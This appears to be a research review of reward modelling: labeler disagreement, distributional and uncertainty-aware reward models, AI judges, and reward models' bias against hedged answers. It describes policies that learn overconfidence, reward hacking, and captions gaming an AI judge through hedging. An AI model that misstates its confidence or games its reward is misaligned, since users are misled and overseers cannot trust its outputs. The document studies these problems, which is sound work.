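A pair counted as disputed if labelers chose different winners and at least one of them had a significant preference. About 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were disputed. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, labelers had significant preferences for opposite answers. The two datasets are hard to compare because HelpSteer2 labelers rate each answer individually. A labeler who rates both answers 4 expresses no preference, even if that person would have picked one in a direct comparison.

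### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues listed ten causes of disagreement based on 100 disputed pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labeled another 50 pairs from each. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
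| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |

For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and labelers disagreed about whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one. They also disagreed about two answers to a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other printed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

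Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than labeling errors. More than 75 percent of the disagreements involve factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. But they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the labelers, and people can disagree about two answers of different lengths for some other reason. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on what caused the disagreement over each pair (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

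The labelers also never answered the same questions twice, so some apparent differences between people may come from individuals answering inconsistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that such inconsistency is common.

*Diffusion Reward Models* examines the same datasets and argues that the disagreement is more than small fluctuations around an average. In HelpSteer2, 43.5 percent of answers received helpfulness ratings at least 2 points apart. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because such gaps are common even when opinion has a single peak. Suppose 40 percent of people would rate an answer 3, 20 percent each would rate it 2 or 4, and 10 percent each would rate it 1 or 5. The highest and lowest ratings from three randomly chosen people would then be at least 2 points apart 59 percent of the time. How much disagreement varies between subjects is more informative. In MultiPref,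 labelers agreed completely about harmlessness in 87.1 percent of cases, perhaps because most of the answers contained nothing harmful.

### Score gaps on disputed pairs

A reward model that tracked these disagreements would score disputed answers closer together than answers with a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues trained models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's merged ratings scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when no labeler opposed the majority's choice. The average gap was 1.22 points for disputed pairs, 1.34 for pairs in which each answer had a strong supporter, and still 0.86 when most labelers had called a tie.

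Some separation is justified, since a pair that splits four labelers 3 to 1 counts as disputed but still has a majority winner. However, a model that learned the vote shares would distinguish such a pair from a unanimous one much more sharply. Training on every judgment didn't solve the problem, because it made the Bradley-Terry model less confident about every kind of pair. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave the answer it scored higher fell from 79 to 67 percent for agreed winners and from 66 to 58 percent for agreed ties.

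Zhang and colleagues measured detection directly by treating a small gap as a sign of strong disagreement and calculating the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair shows a stronger sign of dispute than a randomly chosen agreed one. Suppose two disputed pairs have gaps of 0.3 and 1.2, and two agreed pairs have gaps of 0.8 and 2.0. The disputed pair has the smaller gap in three of the four possible matchups between a disputed pair and an agreed one, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

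The Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref, where a 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.49 and a 70-billion-parameter one scored 0.40. If strong disputes are as common in the test set as in the full dataset, only about 55 of the 500 MultiPref pairs are strongly disputed, so each MultiPref score is uncertain by about 0.04. Most of these scores therefore can't be distinguished from guessing. A score below 0.5 would mean that disputed pairs tend to have larger reward gaps than agreed ones. This could happen because disputed answers often differ visibly in length, format or willingness to help, and the reward model responds to those differences.

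A small gap between two answers' scores would be ambiguous even in a perfect reward model, because it could mean either that labelers disagree about which answer is better or that everyone finds them equally good.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model can distinguish a tie from a dispute because it predicts how widely people's scores vary. Zhang and colleagues' main version works as follows:

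1. For each answer, the model predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a bell curve of the scores that different people would give.
2. The difference between A's and B's scores then follows a bell curve with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ accounts for people judging similar answers alike. In training, it equals the share of labelers who called a tie, multiplied by a constant.
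3. Fixed cutoffs turn the difference into a label. Between −0.5 and 0.5 it is a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 A is slightly better, and from 1.5 upward A is significantly better. The same cutoffs with a minus sign apply to B.
4. The area under the curve in each region gives the predicted share of labelers who choose that label. Training brings these shares closer to the actual ones, using every labeler's judgment.

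The next table shows the predicted labels for two pairs with equal means and no correlation. Bradley-Terry would give A a 50 percent chance of winning in both pairs.

| Standard deviation of each score | B significantly better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 4% | 92% | 4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 22% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

Zhang and colleagues looked for disputes by calculating |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), and they tuned λ on separate pairs. A low value means that the spreads (σ) are wide relative to the difference between the means (μ).

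They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 that predicts what share of labelers will give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. They measure dispute by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. This product reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of labelers are predicted to choose 1 and the other half 5, and it is 0 when all are predicted to choose 3.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed a mean-and-variance model earlier. It learns only from which answer won, and its loss when A wins is

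−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The table compares the methods. Accuracy is the share of individual judgments that the model predicts correctly.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
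| Bradley-Terry, all judgments | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new methods detect disputes better than chance, and the mean-and-variance model does so without losing accuracy, but a developer could not rely on them to sort individual pairs. If the measure of dispute follows bell curves of equal width for strongly disputed pairs and for all others, then at an AUROC of 0.615, a developer who accepts false alarms on 10 percent of the other pairs would catch only about 19 percent of the strongly disputed ones. In MultiPref, about four out of five flagged pairs would be false alarms. For the classifier on HelpSteer2, about seven in ten flagged pairs would be false alarms.

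The earlier loss predicted preferences much less accurately here, although Siththaranjan and colleagues found no such drop on Anthropic's comparisons. One known weakness of the loss is that it cannot distinguish a wide spread from a narrow one. A mean difference of 1 with standard deviations of 1 gives A a 76 percent chance of winning, and so does a mean difference of 0.2 with standard deviations of 0.2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that comparisons alone cannot determine this scale. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cutoffs set a scale because they tie particular score differences to "slightly" or "significantly" better.

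The anchor method sets the scale with two yes-or-no labels for each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose an answer has an 84 percent chance of passing the first threshold, set at a score of 0, and a 16 percent chance of passing the second, set at 2. If its scores follow a bell curve, the thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1.

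After training on MultiPref, a plain mean-and-variance model scored 73.2 percent on RewardBench and the anchored versions scored between 78.4 and 82.1 percent. On a second benchmark, at least two of the three anchored versions did worse than Bradley-Terry with soft labels. The yes-or-no labels came from another reward model or a language model judge, so some of the improvement may come from information about quality that the other methods didn't receive.

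When labelers dispute an answer, their scores may form a low group and a high group, which a bell curve can't represent because it has only one peak. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* can represent both groups. It gradually turns random numbers into plausible scores for the answer, repeating this 32 times to build up a distribution. For helpfulness in HelpSteer2, its predictions had separate peaks for 63.2 percent of answers with both low and high human ratings. However, they also had separate peaks for 37.6 percent of answers whose ratings differed by at most 1 point, even though people largely agreed on those answers.

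Distributional models may be more useful for finding conflicts in a whole dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation in predicted scores came from differences between answers rather than from the spread around each answer. In their mean-and-variance model, this share was 89 percent when all labelers judged helpfulness, 77 percent when all judged harmlessness, and 53 percent when the data mixed both kinds of comparison. A developer who saw such a drop would have reason to check whether labelers had followed different instructions, even without knowing which comparisons were affected.

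### Predicting each labeler

A distribution can show that 40 percent of people will dislike an answer, but not who they are. *Jury learning*, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead predicts how each labeler would judge an item. The developer then decides whose predicted judgments count, as if choosing a jury. For the chatbot that advises college applicants, a developer could give low-income students half the jury seats, even if they supplied only a fifth of the labels.

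This makes it explicit whose views count, but it requires recording who gave each label and collecting enough labels from each person. MultiPref's 189 labelers judged about 225 items each, while HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 labelers averaged 75. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites later methods that personalize rewards or protect groups with different preferences. It also cites PRISM, a project with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, which found that preferences depended on the person and the context.

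*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains separate models for different countries but gives local judgments less weight the more they conflict with a global reward model, on the assumption that extreme disagreement is more likely to be an error than a cultural preference. If that assumption is wrong, the method gives the least weight to the judgments on which a country differs most from the rest of the world.

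### Model ignorance and human disagreement

A reward model's prediction can also be uncertain because the model was trained on too few similar answers. If no labeler judged advice about cleaning musk ox wool, the model has little basis for predicting what people would think of it, even if they would all agree. Researchers call this *epistemic* uncertainty, and they call variation in the labels themselves *aleatoric* uncertainty. Collecting more labels reduces epistemic uncertainty but doesn't remove a true 60 to 40 split in people's judgments.

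*RewardUQ* (2026) notes that developers usually measure ignorance by training several reward models and comparing their scores, while mean-and-variance models estimate the variation in labels. The two measures can give opposite results. Ten reward models can agree perfectly about a pair that people dispute, if all ten correctly predict that 60 percent of people prefer the short answer about the sweater. Conversely, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found meaningful disagreement among ten small scoring layers that shared one language model and the same training data. Since the labels were identical, this disagreement came from the models.

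*RewardUQ* compared several ways of measuring ignorance in reward models. It gives each score an interval and counts a predicted preference as confident only if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Model size and the starting model affected the results more than the choice of method did. Most earlier projects started from general language models and could have done better with models already tuned for judging answers.

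Some methods combine both kinds of uncertainty. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a mean-and-variance model on data in which they had reversed some of the labels. Its measured uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell again, as it should, because a dataset with every label reversed is consistent. The uncertainty was also higher for unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Chinese text. A high value therefore doesn't show whether the cause is conflicting labels or unfamiliar material. Randomly reversed labels are also a poor substitute for labels from two groups with stable, opposing tastes.

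### What to do about a predicted dispute

The best response to uncertainty depends on its cause. If a topic has too few labels, as with musk ox wool, the developer can collect more. If people have already given conflicting judgments, the developer can lower the reward, discard the pair, have the system ask the user what they want, or set a fixed rule.

Lowering uncertain rewards is meant to stop a policy from earning high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the reduction should be. They imagine an adversary who can make the predicted reward distribution worse but pays a price for changing it. The policy then receives

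effective reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the predicted distribution of rewards r. For simplicity, they use the same β as in the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If the distribution is a bell curve, the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2β).

The penalty can be severe when people disagree about an answer. Suppose 60 percent of people would score an answer 1 and 40 percent would score it −1, so the mean is 0.2. With β at 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.91, close to the minority's score. The bell-curve version gives −4.6, far below either group's score. Hahami and colleagues state that the correction is useful only if the variance comes from gaps in what the reward model has learned. When it comes from differences in taste, the penalty trains the policy to avoid answers that some people love and others dislike. A request for a refried bean recipe in the style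 of "Jabberwocky", one of the disputed prompts in MultiPref, would probably get a blander poem.

Penalties make more sense when low scores are a sign of harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They trained the models on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so for 25.1 percent of the prompts. Their categorical model, which predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores, did so for 32.1 percent when they used its average score and 13.4 percent when they used the score at the bottom 1 percent of each predicted distribution. The categorical model's accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66.2 percent with either score, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

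This result concerns only which answers a reward model prefers, since Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on the cautious scores. The conflict was also between two known goals, and if a developer knows which labelers judged harmlessness, training a separate model for that goal is more direct. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer for 3.7 percent of the prompts, though it was useless for judging helpfulness.

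Sun and colleagues trained a policy with an uncertainty penalty. When a separate language model compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's, the policy's win rate peaked at 54.7 percent, against 49.1 percent for a policy trained with a Bradley-Terry reward. The policy with the penalty also kept improving until step 960 instead of step 640. Without the penalty, the policy did about as well as with Bradley-Terry, and when the penalty was five times as large as the best setting, it failed to learn a stable strategy.

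It isn't clear how much of the gain came from avoiding uncertain answers. Sun and colleagues measured an answer's uncertainty by how much its predicted distribution overlapped with those of other recent answers. An average answer overlaps with many others even when its own spread is no wider than theirs. If all standard deviations are 1 and the other answers have means of 0, an answer with a mean of 0 has an overlap of 1, while one with a mean of 3 or −3 has an overlap of 0.32. At their penalty weight of 10, the average answer would get a reward of −10, and the clearly bad answer, with a mean of −3, would get about −6.2. Real scores are more spread out, but the penalty can still change rewards for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

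*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) presents a method that discounts rewards separately for model ignorance and labeler disagreement, so a developer could choose to reduce only the first. The method cut exploitation of faulty rewards by up to 93.6 percent, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, with programs in place of human labelers. Singha also assumes that rewards are less accurate where labelers disagree, which may not be true for matters of taste.

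Uncertainty may be more useful for deciding when not to rely on the reward model than for adjusting its scores. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean score improved the selection of the best answer by less than 0.4 percentage points. Setting aside the 30 percent most uncertain decisions raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points on one benchmark and by an average of 2.8 points on another. An ordinary reward model can also be used to set aside decisions where the scores are closest, so the predicted spread may not explain the whole gain.

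Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove predicted disputes from training or handle them specially. At the detection rates they report, most of the pairs removed would be ones on which people don't strongly disagree. Removal would also lose evidence about style, as discarding ties does. Developers who use soft labels instead could use the predictions to help decide which pairs need more votes.

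Asking the user works best for underspecified prompts, which were involved in about a fifth of the disputes. Only the user knows whether "pretend you are a PostgreSQL server" calls for a description or a command prompt, and the system can find out with one question. Users would tire of being asked about length before every answer, so a saved preference or a short answer with an offer of more detail is probably better. When labelers disagree because some of them missed an error, the system should check the facts rather than ask the user for a preference.

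A fixed policy suits disputes about refusals. For example, a developer may decide that the system should refuse whenever any labeler considers a request unsafe. This rule overrides the labelers' vote, so the developer has to justify it on grounds other than the vote.

A system can also report the disagreement. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) trains a language model to classify text and rewards it for stating a confidence close to the human split. If 60 percent of labelers call a sentence subjective, the ideal confidence is 60 percent. This target is reasonable when the question is how people see something, but a 60 to 40 vote on whether peroxide damages wool doesn't mean the probability of damage is 60 percent.

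### AI judges on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested a language model as a judge. They gave it the standard instructions from Arena-Hard, a popular test of chatbots, and recorded how often it picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Labelers agree on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disputed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
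| Strongly disputed | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Naming a winner in a disputed pair can be right, since a clear majority may prefer one answer. But the judge was just as decisive when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed, so its decisiveness is a poor guide to how people would vote.

When labelers disagreed about whether to comply with a potentially harmful request, the judge chose the complying answer in 68 percent of cases and the refusal in 18 percent. Among refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77 percent of comparisons against those that didn't. Refusals that clearly said the model could not comply at all won only 22 percent. A model that followed a developer's policy of brief, plain refusals would therefore get a lower score.

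The judge also penalized clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues collected acceptable responses to underspecified prompts from the CocoNot dataset and had the judge rate them from 1 to 10. Responses that covered several readings of the prompt averaged 8.48, while those that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.94. A judge that sees only the clarifying question sees that the answer is missing, but not the better answer that may follow. Covering several readings may still be preferable when the answer is short and asking would make the user wait.

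Zhang and colleagues looked for the same problem in WildBench, a widely used test whose prompts come from real conversations. They ran their classifier on answers from five leading models and inspected the 50 prompts with the highest predicted disagreement. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of these, one model asked for clarification, and its response lost five times. Six cases are too few to establish a rate, since a fair coin has an 11 percent chance of landing heads at least five times in six tosses, but the result matches the larger difference in ratings on CocoNot.

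Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop a test from penalizing systems that ask clarifying questions or follow a consistent refusal policy, but it would not reward developers for building them. For underspecified prompts, a fairer test would supply the user's reply to the system's question and judge the answer that follows. For refusals, a test could check whether the system follows the developer's stated policy.

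## How reward models score hedged answers

A *hedge* is wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but peroxide may yellow wool." Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, just as AI judges tend to give clarifying questions lower scores. A policy trained on a reward model's scores can learn to leave hedges out, even when its answers are likely to be wrong.

Users then lose a signal they rely on. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a system's answer. People chose to rely on the answer nearly 90 percent of the time after an emphatic opening such as "I'm sure it's", and about as often after a plain one such as "The answer is". After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90 percent of the time. A policy can therefore mislead people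 without using emphatic wording, because they take a plain statement as a confident one.

In a follow-up game with feedback, Zhou and colleagues included five overconfident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Players did worse in those rounds and still made the right choice only 86 percent of the time in later rounds, when the system's confidence matched its accuracy. Players who had instead seen five hedged right answers recovered to 98 percent.

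### Bare phrases and confidence scores

Zhou and colleagues examined whether this overconfidence came from training on human feedback. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, while models trained with RLHF did the reverse. They then tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant on questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", using 30 common openings as the responses. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The responses stopped before naming a city, so the scores reflect only the wording of the openings and don't show how much hedging would matter relative to correctness in a complete answer.

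The comparisons used to train that reward model contain a much weaker bias against hedges. Hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of the chosen texts and 5.02 percent of the rejected ones. In direct matchups, labelers chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones and 8 percent less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain texts 9 percent more often than emphatic ones, so they were biased against hedges but not in favor of emphasis. A 9 percent difference corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of less than 0.2, while the reward model's scores for plain and hedged openings differed by 5.89 points. Testing the model on fragments probably accounts for some of the discrepancy.

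In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of complete answers from the RewardBench test, added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, and attached a random confidence score to each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models favored the copy with a score of 7 to 10 over the copy with a score of 0 to 3, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair.

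Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model further training on four versions of each pair. If R is the score, c the chosen answer, r the rejected one, and "high" and "low" the attached confidence, the loss is

−log σ(R(c, high) − R(c, low)) − log σ(R(r, low) − R(r, high))

Leng and colleagues train the reward model to favor high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. But a chosen answer is only the better of two, and both may be right or both wrong. They reduced this problem by keeping only pairs with a large difference in quality, so this training includes no examples of nearly equal answers.

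The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the policy's reward. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores the rest, and calculates

reward = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

where r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose Δ is 0. An answer that scores 1 earns 2 with full confidence and 0 with none, while an answer that scores −1 earns −2 with full confidence and 0 with none. Because the reward changes linearly with s, the policy always does best at one extreme or the other, and it has no incentive to report 6 out of 10. The average also mixes different prompts, although Bradley-Terry training only determines score differences between answers to the same prompt.

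The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered without written reasoning. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy. AUROC here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Training | Calibration error, SciQ | Calibration error, CommonsenseQA | Calibration error, TruthfulQA | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | AUROC, CommonsenseQA |
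|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 71.8% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 76.4% | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, uncorrected | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 77.5% | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 77.1% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 77.0% | 0.58 |

Ordinary PPO did not increase the calibration error on these three tests. The error rose when the policy had to state its confidence during training and the uncorrected reward model scored the result. Both corrections reversed this, but on CommonsenseQA stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than under ordinary PPO. The corrections seem to have lowered confidence for right and wrong answers alike. The first correction did improve the separation for a Mistral model that reasoned step by step about grade-school mathematics, raising the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.60. Scores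 on two tests of general chat ability stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

AI judges have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which language models marked answers correct or incorrect against a reference answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge accepted 95.0 percent of GPT-4's correct answers in plain form but only 47.8 percent after the researchers added hedges. The 70-billion-parameter version's acceptance rate fell much less, from 94.8 to 91.8 percent.

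### Tests on current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, retested the OpenAssistant reward model along with four newer ones. They compared answers that began "The answer is…" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". They wanted a reward model to rank direct right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers.

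All five models usually preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, except that the AllenAI model chose the hedged one 62.6 percent of the time on one of the four datasets. Hedging the right answer also made the models less likely to choose it over a direct wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In the table, the middle columns give results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, before and after a correction. The last column gives the average over all four datasets before the correction.

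| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong to direct wrong | Prefers hedged right to direct wrong | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 37.6% → 48.9% | 46.0% → 50.5% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6 billion | 2.9% → 82.9% | 30.9% → 78.2% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork Qwen, 8 billion | 6.1% → 69.7% | 55.6% → 79.9% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI Llama, 8 billion | 28.3% → 80.4% | 56.8% → 81.3% | 22.6 points |
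| Skywork Llama, 8 billion | 2.4% → 47.1% | 46.3% → 73.0% | 27.1 points |

The older model lost the least accuracy, but its results imply that it picked the right answer only about half the time even without a hedge, so it had little accuracy to lose. The Skywork Llama model led the RewardBench 2 ranking when Fein and colleagues wrote, so a high score on a general benchmark doesn't rule out this bias.

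The correction changes the reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers h from which the last layer calculates the score. Fein and colleagues averaged h over hedged answers and over direct answers with the same content. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents hedging. For every new answer, they removed the part of h that lies along p:

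corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

With α at 1, the score no longer depends on that direction. The correction also made the models' preference for direct over hedged answers depend more on whether they could identify the right answer. On MMLU questions that the Skywork Llama model ranked correctly, it preferred the direct version of the right answer 99.7 percent of the time before the correction and 65.4 percent afterward. On questions that it ranked wrongly, the figure fell from 98.6 to 33.7 percent. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 percent.

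Correcting for confidence labels gave less consistent results. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to right answers and checked whether a reward model favored higher confidence on the questions it ranked correctly. A full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama. With α at 0.5, Skywork Llama stayed at 0.35. Removing the whole direction also removes useful information from a model that already uses confidence sensibly.

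These tests used one hedging phrase and questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected scores for hedges, so they did not show that a policy would learn to hedge when it should.

### From the scores to the policy

A policy does not always learn its reward model's bias against hedges. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy for 600 steps with the Skywork Llama reward model, which had lost 27.1 points when the right answer was hedged. With unmodified rewards, the policy's stated confidence was the same after training as before.

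When the researchers subtracted a length penalty of 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) from the reward, the policy wrote shorter answers, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that blocking one way to earn reward pushes the policy toward others correlated with it. A simpler cause may also be that hedges make answers longer. At the larger penalty, a ten-token opening hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points.

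Correcting the bias against hedges carries the same risk, because it might push a policy toward another feature that the reward model overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to tell which it was.

### Systems that hedge too much

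Labeling instructions can also lead a model to hedge too much. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests that this happened partly because OpenAI had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge. The reward model may then have learned to reward hedges in general. OpenAI did not measure how often InstructGPT hedged too much.

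*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a safeguard against the same fault in a system that writes image captions. Some captions could exploit the AI judge through systematic hedging, so the method multiplies a caption's reward by

e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

Longer captions can contain more hedges before the penalty starts. One excess hedge reduces the reward by about 10 percent, and five reduce it by 39 percent. The rule discourages hedging only when the reward is positive, because moving a negative reward closer to zero raises it.

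A reward model can also penalize hedges while rewarding vagueness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared specific answers with vague ones, such as the claim that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". That claim expresses no doubt but is too vague to disprove easily. On 100 such pairs, mostly about language technology, the preferences of four Skywork reward models differed from the majority choice of three human judges more than half the time, and the models favored the vague answer more often than people did. A policy trained on such scores could learn to avoid detectable mistakes by being vague, without ever expressing uncertainty.

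### How discarded ties could increase the penalty

The treatment of ties may be one cause of the bias against hedges, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose labelers compare a confident answer with a hedged one 100 times. The confident answer wins 40 comparisons, the hedged answer wins 10, and 50 are ties. If the developer discards the ties, the confident answer has won 40 of 50 comparisons, so the target is 0.80 and the reward gap is 1.39. If each tie instead counts as half a win for both answers, as with a target of 0.5, the combined target is 0.65 and the gap is 0.62. Discarding the ties more than doubles the penalty for hedging, even though those judgments gave no reason to penalize it.

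Whether 1.39 is too large depends on how people decide to call a tie. The 100 judgments imply a gap of 1.39 under Davidson's model and 0.90 under the Rao-Kupper model, so 0.62 is too small under either. Nobody has established which model better describes ties between confident and hedged answers.

When some kinds of pairs produce more ties than others, discarding ties stretches some gaps more than others, so a developer can't compensate by raising β. Suppose labelers also compare a right answer with a wrong one 100 times, and the right answer wins 76 comparisons, the wrong one wins 19, and only 5 are ties.

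| Treatment of ties | Gap for confidence (40 wins, 10 losses, 50 ties) | Gap for correctness (76 wins, 19 losses, 5 ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Counted as half a win each | 0.62 | 1.30 |

When ties are discarded, confidence raises an answer's score as much as correctness does, so a reward model that added the two effects would score a confident wrong answer and a hedged right answer equally. If each tie is instead counted as half a win for each answer, the hedged right answer would score 0.68 higher than the confident wrong one.

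Discarding ties could help explain why reward models often score a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one, as Fein and colleagues found. It can't explain why they score a direct wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge, because that result depends only on the direction of the preference, which discarding ties doesn't change. It also doesn't directly explain the results of Leng and colleagues. Ordinary training data rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so there were few ties involving them to discard.

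No published experiment appears to have varied only the treatment of ties or neutral labels and then measured hedging. In the closest experiments, Chen and colleagues measured translations and summaries, Ali and colleagues measured toxicity, and Lightman and colleagues measured final answers. Researchers could test the effect on hedging directly with fairly few resources. They could train several reward models on the same comparisons, changing only how ties are handled, and then have each model score hedged and direct versions of the same answers.

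### Labelers' tastes and missed errors

Discarding ties can only enlarge a preference that the other comparisons already contain, so confident answers must win more often for some other reason, perhaps because labelers dislike hedges. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a program to find the features that predict people's choices in seven datasets, after adjusting for length and removing most questions with an objectively correct answer.

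| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than neutrality | −8% |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person | No clear effect |

Whether people prefer hedged answers therefore depends on the setting. Reddit readers voted for definite advice, while PRISM's participants, who often discussed controversial subjects, preferred more neutrality. The Anthropic figure combines hedging with deflection, so labelers may have objected only to answers that avoided the question. Movva and colleagues analyzed only comparisons with a winner, so we can't tell from their results how many people were indifferent to a hedge.

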